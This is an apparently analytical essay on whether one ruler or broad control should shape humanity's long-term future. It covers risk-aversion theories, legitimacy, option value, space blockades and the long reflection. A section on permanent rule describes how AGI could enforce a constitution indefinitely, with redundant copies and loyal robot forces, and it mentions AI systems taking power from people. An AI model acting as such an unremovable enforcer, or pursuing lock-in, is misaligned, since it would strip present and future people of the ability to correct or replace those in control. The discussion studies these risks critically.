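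You are reckless if you make every trade and timid if you stop at some point, because stopping means refusing a tiny extra risk for a vastly greater prize, however great that prize is. The only other option is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each trade is an improvement but the last position is worse than the first. Views that put an upper limit on value are timid. Near the limit, they imply that we should protect a good future from a tiny risk, whatever we give up to do so.

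Hayden Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. He argues that anyone who rejects it must either deny that "better than" is transitive or deny the very weak principle that a big enough improvement in a prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. They may also have to let their choices depend on distant events that they can't affect. A choice between regimes on Earth could then depend on what happened long ago in another galaxy.

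An argument by the philosopher Christian Tarsney also centers on distant events. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Almost everyone agrees that choosing a dominated option is irrational. In the worked choice, neither regime dominates the other. Broad control is certain to reach 0.2, while one-person rule has only a 40% chance of doing so, but only one-person rule has any chance of reaching 0.9.

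Tarsney points out that humanity's future is only part of what exists, so someone who cares about the total value of the universe has to add the value of everything else, which is extremely uncertain. Suppose this background value doesn't depend on who rules humanity, and its probability falls off exponentially on either side of a central value. If its average distance from the centre is more than about 1.5 times humanity's attainable value, one-person rule dominates broad control, because it has a better chance of bringing the total above any given level.

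This reverses the cautious person's verdict. Under Buchak's theory, anyone whose risk function always rises with p must reject dominated options. Someone with r(p) = p² should therefore choose broad control if they count only humanity's future, and one-person rule if they count the whole universe. Wide uncertainty about the rest of the universe blurs the differences between the ruler's three outcomes, so little more than their average matters.

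The reversal depends on the tails of the background distribution. If the background were normally distributed, one-person rule would never dominate, however wide the background was, because the 5% chance of −1 would always matter most far enough into the worst cases. The argument also doesn't support gambling on minuscule chances, since the one-in-a-trillion gamble would dominate saving a hundred lives only if the typical uncertainty about everything else were at least 100 trillion lives.

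Someone could also preserve their risk aversion by counting only the difference humanity makes. Like limiting that difference, this would sometimes require them to choose a dominated option. People who only want the universe to contain as much good as possible would find this hard to defend.

### The independence objection

The usual objection to Buchak's theory is that it violates independence, the rule about mixing options that Wilkinson's extension of expected value theory also violates. The standard example goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give a simple version. Many people prefer a guaranteed small benefit to a gamble with a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people may prefer a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one.

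The two choices differ only in the other 98% of cases, where both options give the small benefit in the first choice and nothing in the second. Anyone who maximises expected value would take the chance of the large benefit both times if it were more than twice as good as the small one, and neither time if it were less. With r(p) = p², a person declines that chance in the first choice and takes it in the second whenever the large benefit is between 4 and 200 times as good.

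Uncertainty about the controllers' values can produce the same kind of switch. Suppose there is an even chance that reflection would lead nearly everyone to the right values, so that either regime would produce the best future. Otherwise, the odds are the same as in the worked choice. Broad control then has equal chances of 0.3 and 1, so with r(p) = p² it is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475. One-person rule has a 97.5% chance of at least 0.1 and a 70% chance of 1, so it is worth −1 + 1.1 × 0.975² + 0.9 × 0.7² = 0.487. The cautious person therefore narrowly prefers one-person rule.

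If they then learned that reflection wouldn't help, they would face the original choice again and strongly prefer broad control. They switch because squaring a probability makes an increase count for more when the probability is already high. Raising the chance of the best future from zero to 40% adds 0.16 to its weight, but raising it from 50% to 70% adds 0.24.

Buchak would reply that the rest of the gamble matters, because whether an outcome counts as a bad case depends on what else might happen. Someone who cares more about bad cases therefore has no reason to rank two parts of a gamble the same way regardless of the rest. Knowing how good and how likely the outcomes are doesn't tell us how to combine the two. Averaging the values by probability is one way, and she sees no reason why everybody must use it.

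This is a fair defence of the preferences themselves. But someone who chose the ruler while unsure about reflection, and then got the bad news, would regret the choice even though they had already allowed for that possibility. They might even prefer not to hear the news. People can often reverse such choices in everyday life, but nobody could reverse a transfer of permanent control (*Irreversibility and the correction of errors* discusses the value of being able to change course). A cautious person who expects to learn more would therefore do well to judge each regime by the preferences they will have afterwards.

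### Whose attitude to risk should count

The choice of who controls the future affects everyone, and people differ in how much risk they would accept. One way to decide whose attitude to risk should count is to imagine everyone choosing behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing which place in society they will occupy.

The economist John Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil should assume they have an equal chance of being anybody and maximise expected utility. They would then choose the society with the highest average well-being. Rawls thought that they couldn't assign such probabilities and should use maximin, and so choose the society where the worst-off people do best. If everybody in a given future fared equally well and the scores measured how well, Harsanyi's choosers would take the bet on one ruler in the worked choice and Rawls's would refuse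 it.

Buchak takes a position between them. She accepts Harsanyi's equal chances but lets people behind the veil be risk-averse, so they choose a society that gives extra weight to the worse off without ignoring everyone else. Because many attitudes to risk are reasonable, she has to explain which one these people should have, and she starts with how we make choices for others.

Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle extremely painful, while ice would do little good and no harm. You might gamble on heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him. Under her Risk Principle, when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, but if we do know his attitude, we should use it.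 She argues that if most people like chocolate ice cream, that is a reason to buy it for him, but the fact that most people would take a risk isn't a good enough reason to impose it on him when a sizeable minority wouldn't take it.

She defends this by considering what we could say to people afterwards. Someone in severe pain from the heat deserves a better answer than "you might have had a spasm". Someone whose spasm the ice didn't relieve can more easily accept that heat might have been much worse. People living under a tyrant could likewise ask why anyone had gambled with their lives, and "you might have had a wonderful ruler" would be a poor reply. People living in a mediocre future would have a weaker complaint that nobody aimed higher.

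Pettigrew agrees that cautious people should count for more but thinks Buchak goes too far. Under her principle, a one-in-a-million chance that someone was very cautious would be enough to rule out a risk. He thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people fear them too much to agree. He would average the attitudes of everyone affected, giving extra weight to the more cautious only where someone might come to harm. He imagines a climber roped to seven companions at a dangerous point on a mountain. Three of the eight prefer to go down and five prefer to go on, but he thinks she should lead them down.

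Suppose that, in the worked choice, some people maximise expected value and the rest are more cautious, with r(p) = p². Averaging their risk attitudes favours broad control once the cautious group has more than 39% of the weight. If each cautious person counted double, the group would need to be only about a quarter of the population.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't see why other people's attitudes to risk should matter, except when we act as their legal proxies or elected representatives. On Buchak's own account, an attitude to risk is a judgement about how to pursue one's goals and needn't reflect one's interests. They also find it arbitrary to take complaints about too much risk more seriously than complaints about too little. They think the climber should go down for the more familiar reason that she shouldn't expose people to a significant risk of harm without their consent. This also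 explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who agreed to it, without knowing how cautious the patient is in general.

Respecting everyone's attitude to risk can also guarantee a worse result. In Pettigrew's example, Ann maximises expected utility and Bob is slightly risk-averse. Under one option, Ann wins 12 or loses 8 on a coin toss and Bob gets nothing. Under the other, Bob faces the toss and Ann gets 1 for certain. Both prefer the first option, but the total is higher by 1 under the second however the coin lands. Pettigrew notes that someone who maximised expected total utility would overrule them too, so the problem isn't special to risk-averse theories. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) raises a related objection to Buchak's argument. When the future of society is uncertain, as it is in the bet on a ruler, her method sometimes overrides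 what everyone prefers, and sometimes selects an option guaranteed to produce a worse distribution.

People who don't exist yet are even harder to include. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a couple deciding when to have a child. A child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A child born ten years later would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk would favour the other choice. Likewise, a regime that came from a gamble could produce cautious citizens who condemned the gamble, while a regime that came from a safer choice could produce bold citizens who wished someone had gambled.

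If we judged each regime only by the attitudes to risk of the people who would live under it, a ruler might improve his regime's score by raising people to enjoy risk, without making anybody's life better. Caution on behalf of future people therefore has to rest on something other than their actual preferences, such as Buchak's default or a duty not to expose them to harm.

### Consent and legitimacy

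Even a good bet may be wrong to make with other people's lives. Schmidt and Barrett set out three common accounts of what makes a government legitimate: the people it governs consent to it, its decisions come from a fair democratic procedure, or it justifies its laws to all reasonable citizens despite their different values. Someone who seized control of the future would not be legitimate on any of these accounts.

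They also present an argument for setting such objections aside. When many lives are at stake in an emergency, people often accept measures that would normally be wrong. Choices about institutions that shape the distant future could affect trillions of lives, so perhaps we should judge them mostly by their consequences. Schmidt and Barrett report the philosopher John Halstead's view that nearly all major theories of democracy already imply something like this. Most defenders of these theories value democracy partly for its results, and would give it up if the stakes were high enough and another system did better.

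This argument doesn't support the bet by itself, because it makes the decision depend on consequences, and whether those favour a ruler depends on the disputed attitude to risk. A cautious person with r(p) = p² would conclude from the high stakes that nobody should take the gamble. Schmidt and Barrett add that few theorists think a state can make itself legitimate just by doing enough good. They say a government that declared a permanent emergency ought to worry people who care about the long term, because it might lock in bad values.

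A unanimous vote for one-person rule would meet the consent test for the people who voted, but most of those affected haven't been born. Schmidt and Barrett describe a dispute about whether this matters. The philosopher Tyler John argues that whatever makes governments answerable to living people, such as the power to coerce, also makes them answerable to later generations. Ludvig Beckman replies that present governments don't rule future people, who can repeal today's laws. His reply works for ordinary legislation but not for permanent control, which later generations couldn't repeal. So even someone who agrees with Beckman about parliaments should think that a vote to install a permanent ruler needs a justification that future people could accept.

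Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, make a different argument, using Rawls's own theory to question whether justice requires democracy. People behind the veil don't know which generation they belong to, so they would want earlier generations to have avoided extinction and inescapable oppression. Democracies may be bad at this. Voters have little reason to become well informed, since one vote rarely changes anything, and politicians who want re-election prefer quick benefits to precautions against distant dangers. Porter and Gibbons conclude that people behind the veil have some reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice. They would instead allow societies to experiment with other systems, such as choosing legislators by lot or giving better-informed voters more influence.

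Porter and Gibbons don't claim to know that any other system would do better, and they leave open whether other considerations, such as the self-respect that comes from an equal vote, outweigh the risk. They still rule out autocracy, because any system they would allow must protect the other basic liberties. Their definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent oppression, so the ruler's 5% chance of a horrific future would count against him in the same way as a risk of extinction.

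In the worked choice, a cautious person with r(p) = p² would prefer the sole ruler on these grounds only if short-sighted voters added an extinction risk of more than about 32%. This assumes that extinction is worth zero and that one-person rule adds no risk of it. Broad control is then worth 0.3 multiplied by the square of the chance of survival, which falls to 0.137, the value of one-person rule, when the added risk is about 32%. Porter and Gibbons cite Toby Ord's estimate that the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century is about one in six. Even if broad control caused all of that risk and a sole ruler could remove it, the cautious person would still choose broad control.

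## Irreversibility and the correction of errors

The theories of risk in the previous section treat the choice of regime as permanent, which is the worst setting for a gamble. If people could replace bad rulers and keep good ones, a wide spread of possible outcomes would work in their favour.

### Replacing a bad ruler

Suppose there are two periods, and a ruler is equally likely to be good, worth +s in each period, or bad, worth −s in each period. A permanent ruler is worth 2s or −2s in total, so his expected value is zero. If people can instead dismiss a bad ruler after the first period and draw a new one at random, the expected total is s/2. The first period is still worth zero on average. Half the time the first ruler is good, so they keep him and he adds s in the second period. Otherwise they draw a replacement, who is worth zero on average.

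This total grows with the spread. If rulers are worth ±1, the power to replace one is worth 0.5. If they are worth ±10, it is worth 5. A permanent ruler averages zero in both cases. With ten periods the total is about 8s, since people live under one bad ruler on average before they find a good one. The right to buy a share at a fixed price is likewise worth more when the share price swings more, because the holder can choose not to buy if the price falls.

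In the coin example, one chance to replace a single ruler raises the expected score in the next period from 9% to about 18%. Replacing all of a hundred independent controllers raises it only to about 10%, because the group's score varies so little from one draw to the next. After many replacements, the single ruler's expected score would approach 100%, but a group of a hundred would almost never score above 20%. The case for concentrated control is much stronger when dismissal is reliable than the one-off bet argument suggests.

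Dismissal is reliable only if people can recognise a bad ruler. If they judge rulers correctly 75% of the time, the gain in the two-period example falls from s/2 to s/4, and if they are right only half the time, it disappears. Dismissal also fails if the ruler can't be removed. Suppose that, in the coin example, people try to dismiss every ruler who isn't creating the best future, but each of these rulers has a 10% chance of making himself irremovable first. The draws then end with a permanent good ruler 53% of the time. If the chance is 50%, this falls to 18%, compared with 10% for a single permanent draw.

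### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists found the same effect in decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wild area. The development is irreversible, but a society that preserves the area can still develop it later. If people may later learn that the area is worth more undeveloped, a planner who compares only the average benefits will develop too readily. The planner should count the chance to act on new information as an extra benefit of waiting, now usually called option value. Claude Henry (1974) independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, and neither result requires risk aversion.

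In the worked choice from the previous section, broad control was certain to achieve 0.3, while one-person rule had an expected value of 0.405 because of its 40% chance of the best future. Suppose a society could find out what the ruler would do before giving him power. It would install him 40% of the time and otherwise keep broad control, which is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. The option value of waiting to find out is therefore 0.58 − 0.405 = 0.175. For the cautious person with r(p) = p², waiting is worth 0.412, compared with 0.3 for broad control and 0.137 for installing the ruler now. Both the cautious person and someone who maximizes expected value would therefore choose to wait, even though they disagree about whether to install the ruler now.

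The argument for keeping the choice open assumes that people learn something by waiting. But it is hard to find out what someone would do with absolute power without giving it to him, since his conduct in a lesser office may only show how he behaves when other people can stop him. The option also depends on which regime comes first, because a democracy can vote at any time to install a permanent ruler, whose subjects cannot then vote to restore democracy.

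In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Karl Popper (1945) defended democracy on the ground that it lets people dismiss their rulers. He thought political philosophers since Plato were wrong to ask who should rule, and asked instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. In his terms, a government is democratic if people can remove it without bloodshed, for instance by an election, and a tyranny if only a successful revolution can remove it. Since a majority can vote for a tyrant, Popper didn't rest his case on majorities being right. Someone who accepts his view can think a vote's result mistaken and still defend the institutions that let people reverse it.

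Popper's argument depends on voters being able to recognise a disaster after living through it, which is much easier than choosing the best candidate. Easterly and Pennings found that growth records rarely distinguish a good leader from a mediocre one, but people don't need statistics to recognise a famine or a reign of terror. Elections may also lose much of the benefit of a wide spread, because candidates who all promise what the median voter wants offer little variety. Besley and Kudamatsu's successful autocracies, whose insiders could dismiss a ruler, may have come closer to the replacement example. But those insiders were acting in their own interest and might have kept a ruler who was good for them and terrible for everyone else.

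### What could make rule permanent

Rulers have lost power through death, their own mistakes, rebellion, foreign rivals and technologies they hadn't foreseen. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove most of these causes.

Forethought's account of enforcement comes from *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A dominant power could write a constitution of any complexity, build an AGI whose goal was to enforce it, and make military and police robots obey that AGI. It could store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident destroyed them all. It could also reload the original AGI to check whether the systems doing the daily work still had the same goals after they had learned and changed. Forethought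 compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they had meant by the US Constitution.

Rulers might also be able to live indefinitely. Forethought imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Even a ruler who did die could design the values of his successors and his subjects. If he designed his subjects to love him, he would not need secret police.

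People might also make their own values permanent. A religious zealot could edit his mind so that no evidence would shake his faith, and a party loyalist could make her loyalty irrevocable to prove how deep it was. Forethought expects that ordinary people might face pressure to do the same, for example by making themselves permanently horrified by opinions their community finds disgraceful.

Some of these rulers could still change course but never would. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore define lock-in by how much uncertainty remains. A feature of society locks in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain beforehand and only a much smaller range of outcomes is likely afterwards. Society can keep changing within that range after lock-in. MacAskill thinks the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than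 human extinction or AI systems taking power from people.

A ruler doesn't need all these technologies on his first day. Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a government secures its rule for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and uses those twenty to secure the next forty. Suppose the chance of losing power is 20% in the first stage and halves with every stage after that. The government then has a 65% chance of never losing power. If the chance of losing power stays at 20% in every stage, the government has only an 11% chance of lasting ten stages, or about ten thousand years, and its chances keep shrinking after that. Permanent rule requires each stage to be much safer than the one before, and no regime has managed that so far.

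Permanent rule might be harder to reverse than human extinction. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. It also estimates a chance of around 50% that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. These are guesses, but a ruler who had already occupied and fortified the reachable galaxies would leave no room for another civilisation.

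### The first to reach space

Space settlement could make an early distribution of power permanent if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer. Owners could then keep their holdings for as long as they wished, so the initial allocation would shape all later ones, even if some owners traded or gave away what they had. The stars would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began under a "finders keepers" rule, or to whoever was richest if they were auctioned. Settlement could begin soon after AI makes rapid industrial growth possible. Forethought estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output.

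A country could also try to keep its rivals out of space. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) compare two ways of doing this. A leader could occupy the best orbits and the best sites on the Moon, but this would raise a rival's cost of building a comparable presence, roughly $1 trillion, by only about $49–73 billion, or 5–7%. It could instead station interceptors in orbit to destroy rockets during launch. The three estimate that a system covering today's launch sites would cost $150–390 billion to set up, and $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years. The United States could afford this, since Golden Dome, the similar missile shield it is already pursuing, is estimated to cost about $1.2 trillion over the same period.

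Rivals could launch too many rockets at once for the interceptors to stop, attack the satellites, or threaten war on Earth. Stone and colleagues give about a 5% chance that growth in space, protected by such a blockade, would let the leader dominate everybody else. They give about 85% to a large lead that a well-resourced rival could still recover from, and about 10% to a future in which space reflects the balance of power on Earth. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), a podcast episode with Parrack, discusses why SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity. Parrack expects the country to build the means to lock others out but not to use them.

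These percentages are judgements about a contest that nobody has seen. A decisive lead would also go to a country, not necessarily to one person, so the number of people who controlled the future would depend on how that country governed itself and whether those commanding its interceptors answered to anyone.

### How many controllers can lock in a mistake

An AI that could enforce a dictator's wishes forever could also enforce a parliament's. Forethought suggests that America's founders may have passed some of their values on to the very distant future. Their Constitution has preserved recognisable versions of those values for more than two centuries, and a victorious United States might write them into institutions that AI systems enforce. The same Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment to that clause before then. Had the founders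 set no end date, an AI system could have enforced this protection indefinitely.

A majority could also lock in its values without passing a constitution. Max Planck suggested that science advances partly because old scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and moral progress may work the same way. If parents and companies could choose the values of the children and AI systems they created, most would probably choose something close to the morality of their own time. They would do this without a tyrant forcing them, and the next generation would not want to object.

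Competition could have the same effect even if nobody wanted it. Settlers who stopped to think about the best use of a galaxy might lose it to settlers who didn't. Many small choices in the same direction can add up to a change that people could reverse only by acting together, with enormous effort. When many people can take irreversible steps, there are also many chances for someone to take a wrong one. If there is a 1% chance in each generation that somebody does, the chance that it happens within a hundred generations is about 63%.

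Dividing resources limits the damage from permanent mistakes. If each of a hundred owners permanently fixes the use of one hundredth of the galaxies, and ninety of them choose badly, the other ten can still use their shares well. If a world government settles the use of all the galaxies in one final vote, a mistake affects all of them. Permanence is therefore most dangerous when one decision covers everything, whether a single ruler or billions of voters make it.

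A sole ruler could in principle avoid many of these errors. He could forbid a race for the stars, keep several ways of life going, and give up power once people knew more. As Seth Herd argues, he would also have a selfish reason not to bind himself. Forethought grants that a world dictatorship might leave the range of futures open, but it expects most dictators to entrench themselves. Whatever a person values, holding power helps to protect it, and giving it up might look reckless because the next ruler could be a fascist. Longer lives would strengthen the temptation to keep power, because a ruler could enjoy it for thousands of years.

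Even a ruler who does keep his options open keeps them for himself. Popper's citizens can correct a ruler who is content with his own mistakes. A permanent ruler changes course only if he comes to see the mistake, and he judges the results by the same values that may have caused it. (Whether long thought would improve those values is the subject of *Whether controllers' values improve or diverge once they hold power*.)

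### A long reflection

Perhaps nobody should make the choice yet. Several writers have proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity makes itself safe, then works out what is valuable before doing anything it can't undo, such as settling other stars. In a 2018 interview MacAskill suggested it might involve ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he mentioned a million years.

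The delay itself matters very little to people who care mainly about how much of the universe humanity can reach. Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that cosmic expansion puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach each year, so waiting 10,000 years would lose about two parts in a million. People alive today might lose far more if the delay also held back cures and other inventions they needed.

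The greater drawback of waiting is that a catastrophe could happen while people are still thinking. In the worked choice, waiting was worth 0.58 and installing the ruler at once was worth 0.405, so waiting is better as long as it reduces the future's expected value by less than 30%. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe stays at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, and that a permanent ruler would end it on his first day, an assumption that favors installing him. Waiting would then be better only if it lasted less than about 200 years. If a society waited 10,000 years, its chance of surviving would be about one in 80 million, so a reflection of that length makes sense only after people have removed nearly all the risk.

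Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could put off its big decisions until it had reflected on them, or that a society could keep reflecting for 10,000 years without harming its members. He also suspects that people do moral philosophy best while living ordinary lives and facing real choices, which such a society might not offer them. *For A Deep Reflection* concedes that freezing progress for a thousand years while everyone sat and thought would be untenable, and reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan. It still recommends reflecting before anyone transforms the universe, so that private actors don't settle its fate by accident.

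AI might make the process of reflection much shorter. In *Viatopia*, MacAskill (2026) defines the term as a state in which society has not settled on its final goals but is well placed to reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He writes that with so much machine thinking available, the reflection might not take long in calendar time. Some people who work on these questions take seriously the idea that it could take only weeks or months.

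Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, thinks this confuses what he calls learning and becoming. Learning means gaining more accurate beliefs, and AI could speed it up enormously, especially if people trusted its conclusions without checking them. Becoming means changing your values, and he expects that to take about a human lifetime, because hearing what a wiser version of yourself would want doesn't make you want it.

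Handing the decision to an AI system doesn't avoid this problem, because you would first have to choose between a system that pursues what you want now, one that pursues what you would want after long thought, and one that follows the moral facts even if you hate them. Torges argues that nothing the system tells you can settle that choice. If he is right, a few months of reflection would settle many factual questions, such as whether digital minds can suffer, but would leave power with people whose values had barely changed. The future would then depend mostly on the values they started with, much as it would without any reflection.

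At a risk of one in six per century, a reflection lasting one human lifetime, or about 80 years, would carry about a 14% risk of catastrophe. This is well within the 30% limit above, but that limit also has to cover every other way the delay could go wrong.

### Who holds power in the meantime

A pause on settling space would keep options open only if nobody could break it, so some authority would have to be able to stop every launch that could carry settlers. The interceptors that might let one country lock its rivals out of space could enforce the pause equally well, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two uses apart until the pause was due to end. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* article records a broader version of this objection, that removing nearly all existential risk would almost certainly take large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement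 of human minds. The reflection was supposed to leave those decisions open.

The temporary authority might also refuse to step down. Suppose the reflection lasts 80 years, with the 14% risk of catastrophe, and a government that refuses to leave produces a future worth nothing. Waiting then beats installing a ruler at once only if the chance of refusal is below about 19%. A cautious person with r(p) = p², whose alternative is a permanent broad regime worth 0.3, would accept only about a 1% chance of refusal. Both limits are well below 50%, and a government with 80 years to prepare might well reach escape velocity.

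Better arrangements are possible. Several rival powers could share the authority and monitor one another. Forethought thinks countries could sign treaties that AI systems enforce on both sides, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey the treaty, and such treaties needn't be permanent. The AI enforcement that could keep a dictator in power could also make an interim government leave on a fixed date. People would have to agree beforehand on the date and on who should take over, and the enforcing system would have to resist whoever had controlled it for decades.

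Popper's test applies to an interim government too. If people can dismiss it peacefully, they can correct a bad one, but they can also end the reflection early by electing someone impatient. If they can't, its leaders control what people learn and discuss during the reflection, and can extend it until the conclusions suit them.
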